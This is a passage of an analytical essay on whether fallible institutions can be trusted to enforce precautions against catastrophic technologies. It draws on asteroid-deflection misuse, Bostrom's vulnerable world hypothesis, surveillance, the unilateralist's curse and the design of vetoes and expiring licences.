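If the planner refuses the fertiliser licence, somebody has to enforce the refusal. Inspectors must find secret factories, customs officers must intercept smuggled cultures, and other governments must do the same in their own countries. The presumption of fallibility applies to all of them. A critic can therefore accuse the planner of distrusting the officials who would supervise a factory while trusting the officials who would ban it. This accusation grows more serious with the danger, because a worldwide ban may need an enforcer with worldwide power, whose mistakes or crimes could also be worldwide and permanent.

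Granting the licence also relies on institutions, since the company has to maintain its seals and the agency has to notice if it doesn't. The planner depends on fallible people whichever option she chooses, so she can only compare how much each option demands of them and what happens when they fail.

### A defence that is also a weapon

Defence against asteroids could cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*, pointed out that a system able to push an asteroid off a collision course could also push a harmless one onto one. (Carl Sagan, the astronomer, is not the Scott Sagan who studied nuclear accidents.) Sagan and Ostro accepted that making an asteroid hit the Earth is harder than making it miss, but denied that it is orders of magnitude harder. They calculated that about 60 megatons of nuclear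 explosives, not much more than the yield of the largest bomb ever tested, could steer one known asteroid into the Earth in 2070.

Large natural impacts are rare. Sagan and Ostro thought that an asteroid 1.5 kilometres across would end agriculture and probably kill more than a billion people, and that such a catastrophe happens about once in 500,000 years. *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a statistical model of near-Earth asteroids, gives an average of 570,000 to 660,000 years between impacts of asteroids more than a kilometre across, which is a chance of about 1 in 6,000 per century.

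If a perfect defence prevented every such impact, and a deliberate impact did as much damage as a natural one, the defence would do more harm than good once the chance of successful misuse exceeded 1 in 6,000 per century, or about 1 in 600,000 a year. According to Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits*, Carl Sagan thought misuse was almost certainly more likely than the need for the defence. Even a hundred years without misuse would not prove him wrong, because that record would be compatible with a yearly chance of almost 3%.

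Better astronomy has since made the standard stricter. Astronomers have found about 95% of these large asteroids, and none is due to hit the Earth in the next century. The undiscovered ones leave a risk of about 1 in 120,000, so a much smaller chance of misuse would now cancel the benefit. An attacker would also have a long list of known asteroids to choose from. The case for a defence is stronger for smaller asteroids. An asteroid more than 140 metres across could devastate a region, and Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* that one hits about every 11,000 years. Astronomers have found only about half of these.

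An asteroid would make a poor weapon, though, according to Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*. It could kill the attacker's friends as well as his enemies, and he could use it only once. It might also take months to arrive, during which other countries could see it coming and push it away. Deflecting it would be easier than aiming it, because almost any new course would miss the Earth. Someone who wanted to kill everybody could do it more cheaply with a pathogen. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, accepts that the danger may grow if people settle other planets, since a colony on Mars would not suffer from the damage to the Earth's climate.

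Other countries could push the asteroid away only if they had deflection systems too, so this reply supports spreading a technology that Sagan and Ostro wanted nobody to build yet. Suppose, for illustration, that each country with a deflection system has a 1 in 1,000 chance per century of sending an asteroid accurately towards the Earth, and that each of the others would independently have a 30% chance of failing to stop it. With one such country, the risk is 1 in 1,000. With five, there are more possible attackers, but four defenders against each, and the risk falls to about 1 in 25,000. If all five relied on one network of telescopes that missed one attack in ten, the risk would be about 1 in 1,900. Spreading the technology would not help with the fertiliser microbe, because nobody could recall it after its release.

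Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin (2026), in *Enabling planetary defense*, consider the fear of deliberate misuse mostly discredited and worry more that nobody is in charge. When astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 a 1.3% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, two advisory groups backed by the United Nations began work, but neither could order anyone to act. A spacecraft that pushed the asteroid too weakly might have moved the point of impact from one country to another, and the country that launched it might then have had to pay for the damage. A country that did nothing would have owed nothing. Kendal and colleagues expect a threatened country that couldn't rely on others to act alone, perhaps with nuclear explosives that treaties arguably forbid.

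A nuclear programme to deflect asteroids could do harm even if nobody ever aimed an asteroid at Earth, because it might raise the risk of nuclear war. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection* examines this trade-off. Sagan and Ostro estimate that large impacts kill an average of 3,000 people a year. If a nuclear war would kill a billion people, a programme that raised its yearly chance by 1 in 330,000 would kill as many people on average as a perfect defence against those impacts would save.

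Sagan and Ostro advised governments to search for asteroids and put off building anything to move them. They expected a survey to cost about 300 million dollars and to give many decades of warning. Governments would lose almost nothing by waiting, because they could still build a defence if astronomers found a threat. NASA went somewhat further in 2022, when it crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid about 150 metres across and changed the asteroid's speed by 2.6 millimetres per second. An asteroid a kilometre across would be about 300 times as heavy, so the test was a long way from a weapon that could threaten civilisation.

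Waiting works less well for comets from the outer solar system, which may arrive only months after astronomers first see them. Sagan and Ostro thought comets might make up a quarter of the serious danger. They still opposed building a defence against comets, because they considered it unaffordable and likely to create worse risks.

### The urn of inventions

Sagan and Ostro's advice that governments leave a dangerous technology unbuilt was practical because few countries could build it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would happen if almost anyone could build one. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

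His main example is an imaginary world in which anybody could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Among billions of people, at least a few hundred would want to destroy a city, so many cities would soon be in ruins. Real bombs need scarce plutonium or enriched uranium, but physicists learned this only by doing the research.

The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over ten years. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

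- states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes;
- the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where national security is at stake;
- people and states have varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and deserts of magnesium sand, where nobody has ever seen a fire. A chemist there who made a little oxygen and a strong spark could start one that burned across the whole surface. A world could therefore be vulnerable without anyone suspecting it, and a long history without a catastrophic discovery is weak evidence that none is possible.

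### Policing everyone

Bostrom sees little hope in changing everybody's motives or halting technology, and he thinks a complete halt would itself be an existential catastrophe. That leaves far stronger policing to stop lone attackers, and global governance to restrain states that would gain from striking first or polluting. Kristian Ronn, who proposes his own alternative in *The Darwinian Trap*, describes the extreme form of this policing that Bostrom imagines, a "High-Tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, and officials would watch the recording whenever someone behaved suspiciously.

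Such a police force would have to be extraordinarily reliable. If one person in a million wanted to use a weapon that could devastate civilisation on its own, there would be about 8,000 attackers. To keep the chance that any of them succeeded below 1%, the police could have no more than about a 1 in 800,000 chance of missing each one. If they also wrongly detained one innocent person in a thousand, they would detain eight million people.

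Critics also fear a tyranny that nobody could remove. Officials who can find a lone bomber can also find the organisers of an opposition party, and under a world government there would be no free country to flee to. Ronn warns that a global government created only to reduce existential risks could be as hostile to human values as the AI it was meant to control. A permanent tyranny could count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's own definition. Suppose that worldwide policing cut the yearly risk of ruin from new technology from 0.2% to 0.05%, but had a 0.2% yearly chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. The total yearly risk would rise to about 0.25%.

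Bostrom does not claim to have shown that anyone should build such a system. He calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false, and says people must weigh other considerations before drawing policy conclusions. Futurism quotes him telling an audience that mass surveillance and global governance carry "huge downsides and indeed massive risks". *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* is an essay against the surveillance argument. In a comment on the essay, its author conceded that Bostrom offers only one consideration to weigh against others, but still thought he was wrong about it.

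Bostrom also suggests narrower measures. Governments could check the backgrounds of people who work in some biological laboratories, and a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that customers did not need their own machines. These measures would protect against only some black balls, but would require much less power over ordinary people.

### Blocking a safe thing and permitting a fatal one

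People who enforce a precaution can block something safe or permit something fatal. The planner can lift a ban on a safe microbe when better evidence arrives, but she cannot undo the release of a fatal one. By the same reasoning that favoured waiting, she should accept many mistaken bans to avoid licensing one fatal microbe.

That reasoning holds only while someone can discover that a ban was a mistake and end it. A ban on all research into the microbe would stop the studies that could show it was safe. An agency that exists to enforce the ban has a reason to defend it, and if the ban covers the whole world, no country without one is left for comparison. A ban can also be fatal if it blocks something people will need to prevent another disaster. A permanent ban on asteroid deflection would eventually leave people defenceless against a large impact, while a ban that governments could lift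 within a few years would do very little harm.

### When the most optimistic person decides

A ban must also bind everyone who could act alone. In Bostrom's imaginary world, where bombs are easy to make, the American government tries to ban nuclear physics. He thinks an opponent of the ban might then publish the secret, perhaps believing that openness does more good than harm. This person need not be malicious or even unusually careless. If many people judge a risk separately and any of them can act, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse.

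If ten laboratories each have a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous microbe is safe to release, there is a 40% chance that at least one will release it. With a hundred equally competent laboratories, the chance rises to over 99%.

Giving everyone a veto reverses the problem, because the most pessimistic person then decides. Suppose five reviewers judge projects independently, and each would approve a dangerous project 10% of the time and a safe one 80% of the time.

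| Approval needed | Dangerous project goes ahead | Safe project blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer | 41% | 0.03% |
| Three of the five | 0.9% | 6% |
| All five | 0.001% | 67% |

If 2% of projects are dangerous, requiring all five approvals is only better than requiring three if a dangerous project would do more than about 3,500 times as much harm as a safe one would do good. Ruin could easily do that much harm, but most accidents would not.

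This calculation treats every refusal as final. If a company could apply again each year and the reviewers judged afresh, a safe project that needed all five approvals would have an 86% chance of getting through within five years, and a dangerous one would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance. Real reviewers would remember their earlier judgments, and companies would learn how to present their evidence, so both figures are too favourable. But under a strict rule, a right to reapply can still get many more safe projects approved without letting through many more dangerous ones.

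### Designs that expect failure

Hume's maxim about knaves applies to guardians too, so a precaution should survive some failures by the people who run it. The common designs tolerate different failures.

| Design | Failure it tolerates | Failure it does not tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent vetoes | One careless or corrupt approver | A mistake they all share, or an emergency that needs quick approval |
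| Expiry dates | Rules and powers that outlive their purpose | A danger that outlasts public interest in it |
| Outside audit | Insiders who hide or overlook a fault | Auditors who depend on the insiders, or whom nobody has to obey |
| Dispersed defences | The collapse of a central authority | An attack that needs only one weak point |
| Pauses that can be lifted | A false alarm | Rivals who carry on, or pressure to resume too soon |

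Vetoes could restrain both a company and a world authority. In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, Jebari and Adler (2025) argue that global institutions would lower the risk of extinction by making wars and arms races between great powers less likely and by helping states cooperate. These institutions need not form a single state. Jebari and Adler describe a proposal by the political scientist Daniel Deudney under which control over weapons of mass destruction would require the agreement of several separate authorities. One corrupt authority could then do less harm, though several could still do harm by acting together.

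Somebody could also gain control of a veto and use it to block harmless or useful work. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), which defends institutional vetoes over military uses of research, concedes that governments might use them to suppress research into their own wrongdoing. It proposes limiting the vetoes to specific military uses and allowing international observers. Vetoes are also a poor way to run an asteroid defence that may have to launch within months, because a single government could block the launch and so cause the disaster.

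If an agency loses interest, a factory whose licence expires has to close, but a factory held back by a ban can open once the ban expires. The planner should therefore let licences and emergency powers expire automatically, while bans on anything that might cause ruin should stay in force and be reviewed on a fixed date. The shrinking fund for the ozone treaty suggests that a protection could easily lapse once people stop worrying.

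Monitoring is most useful when the people being monitored cannot block it. Nobody at the factories could switch off the foreign instruments that helped expose illegal CFC emissions. But someone still has to act on such findings, for example by closing a factory.

Dispersed defences work badly when attackers need only one weak point, as with DNA screening. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) doubts that better defensive technology could make light regulation of AI safe, because the defences would have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction. If there were five kinds, and the defence against each had an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all five defences worked would be only 59%.

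Ronn wants to disperse enforcement through a market that would score companies on the harm traders expected them to do. Anyone who did business with a low-scoring company would lose points too, so a chip-maker might refuse to supply a reckless AI developer for fear of losing its own suppliers and investors. The scheme needs no world police, but it works best where a few firms control something essential, and it relies on large pension funds to make companies care about their scores. Much of the power would therefore remain concentrated. The scheme also stops working once a dangerous technology no longer depends on scarce supplies, a weakness Narayanan and Kapoor see in nonproliferation.

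Rivals are the main threat to a pause. Bostrom imagines that the physicists of the Manhattan Project had found a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years to settle the matter. They would have wanted humanity to wait, but they might still have tested the bomb for fear that Hitler would get one first. Although a pause can withstand a mistaken alarm, it may collapse even when the alarm is justified if nobody can verify that the other side has stopped too.

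### Central and permanent precaution

The objection that enforcers are fallible succeeds against a single world authority with permanent powers. No rival could expose its mistakes, and nobody could be sure of removing it, so its failure might be as global and irreversible as the disasters it was supposed to prevent. The case for precaution against ruin is therefore also a reason to be cautious about creating such an authority.

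The objection is much weaker against precautions that are narrow and open to revision. The planner could require a microbe that depends on a chemical found only in the factory, give two separate ministries a veto, make the licence lapse every two years, and let a foreign laboratory test the soil. Any of these measures might fail, but one failure would usually leave the others in place. A mistaken refusal would last only until a later application succeeded, and nobody would gain much power beyond control of fertiliser. Fisher and Sandberg's preferred scheme takes the same approach, since officials prepare in advance to change the policy.

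These milder precautions would not be enough if people invented the worst of what Bostrom calls "black balls", such as a technology that let one person kill billions with household materials. Vetoes and licences bind only people who ask for permission, and someone planning such an attack would not ask. Policing everyone might be the only defence, but it would have to work far better than any known police force without becoming a tyranny, and none of the five designs solves that problem.

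People may not have to settle whether fallible institutions can be trusted with precaution. Nielsen discusses Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, which is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, because the order in which inventions arrive can matter even if they all arrive eventually. Nielsen adds that safety should not depend on altruism alone, and suggests taxing companies for the dangers they create. Somebody would have to decide which technologies were dangerous, and would sometimes be wrong, but a later government can correct a mistaken tax or a badly chosen research grant.
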